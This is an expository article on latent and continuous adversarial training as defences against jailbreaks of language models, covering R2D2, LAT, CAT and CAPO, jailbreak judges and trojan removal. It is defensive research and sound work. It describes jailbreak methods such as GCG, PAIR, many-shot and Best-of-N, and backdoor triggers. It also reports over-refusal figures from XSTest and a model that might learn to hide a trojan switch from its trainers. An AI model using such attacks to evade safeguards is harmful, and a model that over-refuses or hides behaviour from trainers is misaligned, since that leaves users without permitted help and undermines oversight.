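# Latent adversarial training as an alternative to enumerating jailbreak styles

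## Why train against attacks that nobody has written down

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a form of safety training for language models. While the model processes a harmful request, an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to push it towards a harmful answer, or at least away from a refusal. The training then teaches the model to refuse anyway. One use of the method is to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Developers hope the model will also resist attacks they have never seen as text.

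Developers normally begin with refusal training. They fine-tune a finished model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples, here harmful requests paired with refusals. This works well against plain requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, and got no harmful answers. When they put the same requests inside a science-fiction story, 30% got harmful answers.

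Adversarial training goes further and puts an attack inside the training loop. The standard formulation comes from image classifiers, where a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can flip the label that a network assigns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

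Here x is an input, y the correct answer, θ the network's adjustable parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner step (the max) searches for the most damaging change in S. The outer step (the min) adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even under such changes. Training alternates between the two steps.

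Projected gradient descent is the usual method for the inner step. It starts from a point inside the permitted region, computes which way the loss rises, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step lands outside the region, the algorithm moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. It then repeats the process from the new point.

If the loss is small for every change in S, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, no attack in S can fool the network. This guarantee doesn't extend to attacks outside S, and training may fall well short of achieving it even within S. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained labelled only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

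For images, S is easy to define as a small region around the original pixel values. Language has no obvious boundary like this. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, point out that an attacker need not stay close to any original text, since any prompt that gets the harmful answer works. A developer who wants to train against jailbreaks therefore first has to decide what to put in S.

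### Training on written attacks

The direct choice is to fill S with text. Developers can collect known attack styles (such as role play, translation and persuasion), write or generate examples of each, and train the model to refuse them. They can also generate attacks during training, so that the attacks adapt as the model improves.

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, takes the second route. Mazeika and colleagues built it around an attack named greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The search favours strings that raise the probability of an answer opening with compliance. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 such attacks. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model with two losses:

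$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The term f(t | x) is the probability the model gives to the harmful text t after the attacked prompt x. The "away" loss lowers that probability, and the "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. R2D2 also resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep it varied.

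Adversarial training made the R2D2 model more resistant to GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the hardest open models to break.

The first difficulty is that searching over text is slow. An image attack can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but there is no halfway point between two tokens, so GCG has to propose substitutions and test them. Mazeika and colleagues put the time for a single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. R2D2 runs for 500 steps with eight attacks each, so building every attack from scratch would take about 1,300 A100-hours. R2D2 keeps a persistent pool of attacks to avoid this. Even so, training took 16 hours on eight A100s, for a model that was small at the time.

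The other difficulty is that the list leaves some attacks out. R2D2 improved the model's resistance to every attack in the HarmBench comparison, but it helped less against those least like GCG, including two in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several diverse attacks for its protection to generalise. That is reasonable advice, but developers would have to keep adding to the list as people find new styles, some as simple as putting the request in the past tense.

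The attacks that turn up most often in tests of these defences are quite unlike one another:

- **GCG** appends an optimised string of tokens, often gibberish, to the request.
- **PAIR** uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies.
- **TAP** does the same along a branching tree of rewrites.
- **AutoDAN** evolves hand-written jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
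- **Persuasive paraphrase** (PAP) rewords the request using techniques of persuasion.
- **Prefilling** supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues.
- **Many-shot** jailbreaking fills the prompt with a long run of examples of compliance.
- **Best-of-N** submits randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

Best-of-N attacks are hard to cover with a list of known jailbreaks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that text prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time when resubmitted with a normal level of randomness in the model's output. The attack depends largely on chance, so training a model on the successful prompts would probably teach it little about the next batch.

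### Moving the attack inside the model

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first turns each token of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at a given token position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and they range from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

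Because a model's layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, someone outside the model can add to it too. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, recorded a model's activations on the word "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added the difference to the residual stream while the model completed other sentences. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult. With the added vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the rate at which GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The prompt stayed the same, but the later layers computed from the shifted state. The vector sets the direction of the shift, and its scaling sets the size (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*,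 2026).

If adding a vector can turn hatred into affection, some other vector can presumably turn a refusal into compliance, and an algorithm can look for it. This is the inner step of LAT. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an answer. With α as the attack, the two kinds of training differ only in where α sits:

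$$\text{attack on the text: } L\big(g(f(\alpha(x))), y\big) \qquad \text{attack on the activations: } L\big(g(\alpha(f(x))), y\big)$$

The set S is now a ball of radius ε around the model's actual activations. Activations vary continuously, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels, and the compute-intensive search over tokens is no longer needed. In principle, the list of jailbreak styles is also unnecessary. If very different jailbreaks all push the activations in similar directions, training against perturbations in those directions would cover them together.

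The argument depends mostly on whether the ball covers the states that real jailbreaks produce. *MIXAT* (2025), a study that combines written attacks with perturbed embeddings, notes that a perturbed embedding generally matches no token. The ball may therefore contain many states that no prompt could produce, which would waste some of the training. Worse, it may miss states that real prompts do produce. The mathematics doesn't settle how well the ball and the space of real jailbreaks overlap, so the only way to find out is to attack the trained model with text.

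### Reading the scores

The result of such a test is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Because a single study may produce thousands of answers, a program called a judge nearly always classifies them as harmful or not. The simplest judges search each answer for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none.

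Phrase matching can overstate an attack's success because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the results with several judges. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that followed a stricter rubric gave 2.7%. When they read the 50 final answers from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

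The stricter rubric was StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It grades each answer from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the judge rates specificity and convincingness on five-point scales, which the formula converts to values between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does vague or incoherent compliance. On 1,361 answers labelled by people, phrase matching overrated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the StrongREJECT rubric overrated it by 0.01. An average StrongREJECT score is not a success rate, because 0.3 could mean that three answers in ten were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer was slightly useful. Some studies therefore set a threshold and count the answers that score above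 it.

Judges also define success differently. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if its code has bugs, whereas StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing the help was. Mu (2026) ran six judges on the same human-labelled answers from two datasets in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The best judge matched the human labels on 92% to 95% of the answers. On the harder dataset, people labelled as failures roughly a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge labelled as successes.

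Errors of this size can manufacture a difference between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected reading as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where a is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one reads 60% and the other 46%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system's answers. The formula has a further consequence for good defences. As the true rate approaches zero, the reading approaches the judge's false-positive rate, so a gap between 1% and 3% may say more about the judge than about the models. Clear refusals are easy to grade, which should keep that floor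 low, but it can matter in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their own results by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their judge had labelled successful were false alarms.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. The same Llama 2 model gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests, but when Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times, without a jailbreak, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them. Counting a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds raises the measured success rate for the same reason.

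The choice of requests can shift a score just as easily. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Models answered 31% to 52% of that set without any attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of answer researchers allow can also change a success rate by up to 30%. If one paper reports a 10% attack success rate and another reports 20%, that is therefore not evidence that the first defence is better. Comparisons are much more trustworthy within a single study, where the same judge scored the same requests on a defended and an undefended model.

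A model can also bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything. A milder fault is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe counterparts that a model should refuse. In 2023 the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Later papers, such as *MIXAT*, often report XSTest as a usefulness score, where higher is better. If a defence lowers attack success but its XSTest score collapses, the model may have learned only to refuse requests that contain certain words.

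R2D2's 5.9% on GCG tells us little about other attacks, because the model was trained against GCG for 500 steps. Its weaker gains against PAIR and TAP are more informative because neither attack appeared in training. Results for latent training also need to be separated into attacks seen and not seen in training. This takes some extra care, since the harmful requests in the training data are text and may already contain a style that the test presents as new. For each version of the method, we therefore need to establish which attacks were absent from training and how the model did on them.

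## The first test on unforeseen failures: untargeted latent training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of LAT on unforeseen failures in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They perturbed the activations of an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model during fine-tuning, then tested each model on failures that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Some were attacks that other researchers had collected. Others were trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model by corrupting its training data and can later set off with a trigger.

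The technique was older. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019) found that parts of an image network stayed vulnerable after ordinary adversarial training. Training the network with its hidden layers perturbed made the whole network more robust and raised its accuracy on normal images. They aimed to resist conventional pixel attacks. The argument that LAT might also stop attacks nobody has thought of comes from a series of blog posts about AI systems that misbehave on purpose.

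### From impossible inputs to edited activations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training an adversary to find inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and then penalising the model for that behaviour. But some of these inputs are practically impossible to construct. RSA-2048, for example, is a very large number that was published as a challenge because its two prime factors are so hard to find. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains those factors, it can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to find such an input.

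Christiano's solution was to make the adversary's job easier. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) explains that the adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input and set two conditions. First, if the model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Second, it must remain fairly easy for the model to behave well on all pseudo-inputs. The second condition excludes descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on them.

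Hubinger turned the proposal into a formal scheme that gives more weight to situations likely to arise once the model is in use. An overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, judges how the model would act in each situation. The scheme does not involve perturbing activations. Hubinger concluded that its success would depend mostly on whether the overseer could see inside the model well enough to judge.

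In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) let an adversary, called the Surgeon, directly edit the model, called the Agent. In the RSA-2048 case, the Agent must contain a switch that records whether the factors have appeared. The Surgeon only has to find and flip that switch, which it can do without the factors. Training then teaches the Agent to behave well even with the switch flipped.

An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. For example, if the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word, and the Agent has no chance to correct it. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each edit.

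A reader of the post pointed out that limiting the size of each edit could prevent the Surgeon from flipping the switch. The switch might be a single activation that is normally tiny and becomes huge when the factors appear. Small edits could not then flip it directly, and finding the right combination of small edits in earlier layers might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones.

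Another reader worried that training would teach the Agent to hide its switch from the Surgeon instead of disarming it. Jermyn agreed that the training creates some pressure toward hiding it, but hoped real robustness would be easier for the model to learn. Jermyn also thought the method would come too late for a model that had already learned to deceive its trainers well.

### What the looser search can promise

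Casper and colleagues applied this reasoning to failures in general, including accidental ones. Many activations correspond to no prompt, so an adversary that searches over activations has more options than one limited to text. Mathematicians call this a relaxation, because it drops the constraint that the attack must be a real input in order to make the search easier.

The relaxation extends the conditional guarantee of adversarial training to prompts nobody has seen. With f, g and L as before, suppose the activations of another prompt x′ lie within a distance ε of the activations of x. Then

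$$L\big(g(f(x')), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta), y\big)$$

This holds because x′ is equivalent to one of the permitted perturbations of x. If training makes the right-hand side small, x′ can do little harm.

Casper and colleagues also hypothesized why the search would be productive. As an input passes through the layers, the network represents it increasingly in terms of the concepts it uses for its task. A small change to the activations may therefore trigger a failure that would otherwise take a very strange input. Their experiments measured how the trained models behaved, which is at best indirect evidence for this hypothesis.

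The full training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters before and after the perturbed layer, and the subscript p indicates how the algorithm measures the size of a perturbation. The inner step again uses projected gradient descent. The attack is untargeted because it pushes the model away from the correct answer without aiming at any particular wrong one.

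A perturbation can be small enough to satisfy the bound and still produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Casper and colleagues therefore clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest activations in the current training batch. This restriction is fairly loose because the same range applies to all neurons, so a neuron that normally varies very little can still move a long way. They also tried scaling the perturbation so that neurons with more variable activations could move further, but this made no clear difference.

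The perturbations are a training exercise, and their value depends on how well the resulting robustness carries over to real inputs. The training was not meant to defend against someone who can edit activations, because such a person has full access to the model and could retrain it.

### An example with two numbers

The guarantee requires that the attack land within the bound and that training succeed everywhere within it. A small invented example shows why both conditions matter.

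Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model refuses whenever h₁ is above 0. A plain harmful prompt produces the activation (4, 0), so the model refuses it. Attack A rewrites the prompt and moves the activation to (−1, 2), a distance of 5.4. Attack B rewrites it differently and moves the activation to (−1, −8), a distance of 9.4. Both attacks work because they move h₁ below 0. The adversary may search only within a distance ε = 6 of the original activation, so it can reach A's activation but not B's.

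At first only h₁ affects refusal, so the inner step spends its whole allowance on lowering h₁ and arrives at (−2, 0). The outer step must now teach the model to refuse there. Many different rules would achieve this, and two of them have very different effects on the real attacks:

| Rule for refusing | Inner step's point (−2, 0) | Attack A (−1, 2) | Attack B (−1, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: h₁ above 0 | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
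| After training: h₁ above −2.5 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| After training: h₁ above −2.5 plus the size of h₂ | Refusal | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |

Under the first new rule, the model refuses both attacks, including B, which was outside the bound. Both attacks still work under the second rule. A works even though it was inside the bound, because its h₁ of −1 is below the threshold of −2.5 + 2 = −0.5.

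After the first step, the most damaging perturbation under the second rule is at about (−0.2, 4.2), or its mirror image below the axis. As training continues, the next inner steps can find these points, and correcting the model there may well repair the region around A. B stays out of reach however long training runs, so the model will refuse B only if what it learned at nearby points generalizes to B. Training therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attack within the bound, and it can protect against one outside it.

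The comparison is even harder in real models, because an attack that adds words to a request also adds token positions, each with its own vector. This leaves no obvious way to measure how far the attacked prompt is from the original, or to choose an ε that would cover it. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that they had no principled way to set the bound, and they ran each experiment with several values.

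In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared this line of work to safety margins in construction. Engineers may design a building to hold five times its maximum expected load, and developers could similarly train a model to withstand stronger interference than it will meet in use. The comparison works only if the stresses are of the same kind. The example model can withstand a push of 6 in one direction and still fail under a push of 5.4 in another. Casper treated it as an open question whether resistance to perturbed activations and to small amounts of retraining predicts resistance to unforeseen inputs, and planned to test this.

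### Images: large gains, with one exception

In all three experiments, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a model on corrupted data to plant eight trojans. They then fine-tuned it on clean data in three ways: with adversarial perturbations of the input, adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer (LAT), and random perturbations of the same layer.

The random version is an important control because noise alone can make a network more robust, and further training on clean data can weaken a trojan without any attack. The random perturbations were as large as the adversarial ones but were not chosen by search. In a space of a thousand dimensions, a random push of length ε typically moves the activation only about ε/30 along any one direction, so it will rarely have much effect along the direction that triggers a particular behavior. If LAT does better than random noise of the same size, the search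 is probably the reason.

The image model was ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and the data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trigger for four of the trojans was a small patch, 64 by 64 pixels. For the other four, it was a feature that some of the photographs already contained. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label.

For the unseen attacks, Casper and colleagues used 18 of the 20 methods in a collection by Kaufmann and colleagues (2019). They left out the two that most resembled the pixel attacks used in input-space training, so that neither form of adversarial training used the attacks in the test.

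Stronger perturbations can make a model more robust but worse at its normal task. Casper and colleagues therefore trained models with several values of ε, saved copies at several points in training, and plotted each copy's accuracy on normal images against its accuracy under attack. The best copies form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other copy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under the frontier means better trade-offs are available.

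Every point on the image frontiers came from LAT. LAT increased the area by 68% more than input-space training did for both the 18 unseen attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare areas on a graph, so they don't mean that LAT stopped 68% more attacks. LAT had almost no advantage on the natural-feature trojans, whose triggers are things that occur in ordinary photographs.

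Input-space training often made the network worse at resisting new attacks. In most runs, most saved copies of the network were less accurate under the 18 attacks than the network was before this training. The harm isn't inevitable, since some runs here improved, and Kaufmann and colleagues had earlier found that similar training could help against their attacks. But the result is worse than in the R2D2 experiment, where training on one attack helped less against dissimilar attacks but did not make them more effective.

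The frontier probably overstates the performance of all three methods, because it includes only the copies that performed best under the test attacks. A developer preparing for unknown attacks can measure each copy's normal accuracy but not its resistance to those attacks. This matters especially for LAT, which Casper and colleagues found less predictable and harder to configure than input-space training.

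The choice of layer raises a similar problem. It is an extra setting that input-space training doesn't have, and Casper and colleagues chose it by looking for good results on both normal and attacked inputs. In ResNet-50, they perturbed the activations after the last main block, which is followed only by an averaging step and the final classification layer. Jermyn had advised against perturbing so close to the output, but it worked well here. In the two language models, early layers worked best.

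### Injury descriptions: a one per cent gain

In the second experiment, Casper and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The data came from Ziegler and colleagues (2022), who had also collected passages that people wrote to fool such a classifier. These passages are the closest thing in the study to written jailbreaks, though the attacker's goal is a wrong label rather than a harmful answer.

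Each trojan was one mislabelled sentence, repeated 250 times in the training data. One sentence described a robot doctor healing a patient and was labelled "injurious". LAT perturbed the third layer of the 24-layer model.

The input-space version used for comparison perturbed the word embeddings, so that Casper and colleagues could avoid searching over text or writing attacks by hand. The experiment therefore compares perturbations at two depths of the same model. It can't show whether LAT would do better or worse than training on a varied collection of written attacks, because none of the methods used written attacks.

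The score was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen injurious passage as more injurious than a randomly chosen harmless one. LAT improved the area under the Pareto frontier by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did on the human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more on the trojans.

Those differences are small, and some of the best trade-offs came from embedding perturbations or random noise rather than LAT. LAT's advantage was in the middle of the range, where a model does reasonably well on both normal and attacked text. Casper and colleagues also compared layers on this same task, scoring them on the human-written attacks, and the third layer did best. Choosing the layer that did best on the test could account for a good part of LAT's gain of about 1%.

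### A chat model: better on harmful text, mixed on trojans

The third experiment is the closest to a safety application. Casper and colleagues deliberately made Llama-2-7B-chat worse by fine-tuning it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 desirable examples under each kind of perturbation, with LAT applied to the residual stream at the fourth of 32 layers. The model therefore had to lose the bad behaviour without seeing any examples of it in this second stage.

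They ran the experiment once on each of two datasets. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset pairs chatbot answers that people preferred with ones they rejected, while BeaverTails is a collection of answers labelled harmless or harmful. Both runs used the same eight trojans. Each was a codeword from the NATO phonetic alphabet, such as "golf", that led the model to produce a memorised nonsense sentence.

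Casper and colleagues measured how probable the model found each kind of text. After successful training, the model should give lower probability to undesirable answers and to the nonsense sentences, and still give high probability to good answers. The results depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Undesirable text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | No clear difference between methods | LAT better than embedding perturbations |
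| BeaverTails | LAT better than embedding perturbations | Embedding perturbations better than LAT |

On the Anthropic data, the models' scores on preferred and rejected answers rose and fell together. Casper and colleagues took this to mean that the two kinds of answer were very similar, in which case no method could have suppressed one without the other. BeaverTails was a better test of harmful text, and LAT did better there. The trojan results are harder to explain, because the ranking reversed even though the triggers and nonsense sentences had not changed. With one result in each direction, there is little reason to expect LAT to remove a trojan from another model.

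With certain settings and stopping points, the training strengthened the trojans, and the model gave the nonsense sentences a higher probability after the clean fine-tuning than before it. This happened with LAT, with embedding perturbations and with random noise. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) had reported another case of adversarial training entrenching a trojan. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice that the trojan had become stronger.

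The untargeted attack may be part of the reason. A chat model can produce an enormous number of wrong continuations, and very few of them involve a particular nonsense sentence about golf. The inner step can raise the loss by making the model write almost any of the others, so it may never come near the state that the trigger produces. Similarly, an adversary that only pushes a model away from its refusal of a jailbreak might produce gibberish, and training against gibberish would not necessarily teach the model to resist a prompt that gets fluent, harmful help.

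Casper and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks, and the probability of a fixed harmful text is a poor substitute for an attack success rate. They suggested that future work choose a set of harmful outputs, let the adversary push the model towards them with few restrictions, and train the model never to produce them. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this targeted approach later in 2024.

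## Perturbing word embeddings, and why it can protect against text

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) built a targeted attack into the training of chat models at about the same time as Casper and colleagues' work. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the token embeddings instead of a hidden layer. They also attacked the trained models with written jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not done.

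### How CAT and CAPO work

For each harmful request x, the inner step adds a vector δᵢ to each token's embedding. Over ten rounds, it adjusts these vectors to make a particular harmful answer ŷ as probable as possible. Each δᵢ can be at most ε long, where ε is a fraction of the average embedding's length. The fraction was mostly between 5% and 10%, although the paper also lists 30% for the two smallest models.

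The outer step then minimises the sum of three losses. E(x) stands for the embeddings of x, and δ* for the perturbation that the inner step found:

$$\underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

As in R2D2, the toward loss makes the refusal y more likely under attack, the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely, and the utility loss keeps the model useful on harmless conversations (x_u, y_u). The refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The training data held seven harmless conversations for every harmful request.

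R2D2's away loss flattens out once the harmful answer is improbable, but CAT's has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by making the harmful answer less and less likely. In early experiments the away loss dominated, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a floor for the toward and away losses, below which further reductions count for very little. They also tried R2D2's away loss, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

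Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model with f₀, a frozen copy of the original, and minimises

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without an attack. The setting β determines the target for h. For Gemma, β was 0.25, which gives a target of 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Beyond that point the loss rises again, which discourages further drift from the original model and so replaces the utility data.

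### Which written attacks got through

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. CAT and CAPO used none of these attacks in training, whereas R2D2 used GCG. Each test used 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

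| Model | Training | GCG success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
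| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The results table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's settings and discussion describe CAT. The paper also gives R2D2's PAIR rate as 40% in one place and 60% in another.

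CAT made every model much more resistant to GCG and AutoDAN. A many-shot attack with 64 examples of compliance had worked on four of the five original models, and it succeeded on every attempt against Mistral. After CAT, its success rate on all four was zero. This is good evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can protect a model against text it has never seen.

PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent prose, is the exception. It still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against CAT-trained Mistral, and on Phi-3-Mini it succeeded exactly as often after CAT as before. CAPO stopped it completely on Phi-3-Mini, so embedding perturbations can protect against rewording, but not reliably. The MIXAT study later tested CAT on paraphrases, and a 2026 study tested it on generated prompts.

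Most HarmBench requests are commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 often refused a command but complied when the same request began with "Could you please". This happened with both harmful and harmless requests, so the models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. When the test requests were phrased politely, CAT-trained Mistral gave harmful answers to 15% of them and R2D2 to 12.5%. Gemma's rate went from 5% to 10% after CAPO. The real rates may be higher, because the judge missed several harmful answers.

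The perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With a one-step attack instead of a ten-step one, it fell by 62.5 points, though the model lost slightly more usefulness.

### How much compute it saves

By the CAT paper's count, one GCG attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, while a ten-round embedding attack takes 20. One training step on an A100 took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

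Xhonneux and colleagues report that a whole training run with CAPO takes 299 times less compute than one with R2D2. Their totals for CAT imply a ratio of about 708. Both ratios assume the R2D2 settings in its code repository, which are 2,000 steps with 32 attacks per step. Mazeika and colleagues described 500 steps with eight attacks each, which would lower the ratios to roughly 19 and 44. The saving is large either way, and the 128-fold saving per attack doesn't depend on the length of training.

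### Vectors that match no word

It is not obvious why CAT protects against text attacks, but it is unlikely to be just a fast way of training on word substitutions. For that to be the explanation, a perturbed embedding would have to amount to a different word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on six ordinary language tasks by perturbing the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B with ε at 0.1. The token nearest to each perturbed vector was always the original one. Those perturbations were very small and came from a single step, so CAT's may move embeddings further.

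Another possibility is that perturbed embeddings and adversarial text disturb the later layers in similar ways. Xhonneux and colleagues found some support for this. Among versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, those that best resisted embedding attacks also best resisted GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. However, a correlation this strong with a p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they compared only four models. They also measured it only for GCG, so it isn't evidence about rewording.

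### A theorem about regression

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for a mathematical explanation. They studied a simple, solvable case of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The prompt contains N examples, each a point xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new point. The model has to predict the new point's label from the examples, without being given w.

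Their model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps, preceded by an embedding matrix that converts each point into a vector. In training, the attacker may shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker works on the input itself and shifts the last M example points by up to ρ each. This stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the expected squared error R under the worst such attack satisfies

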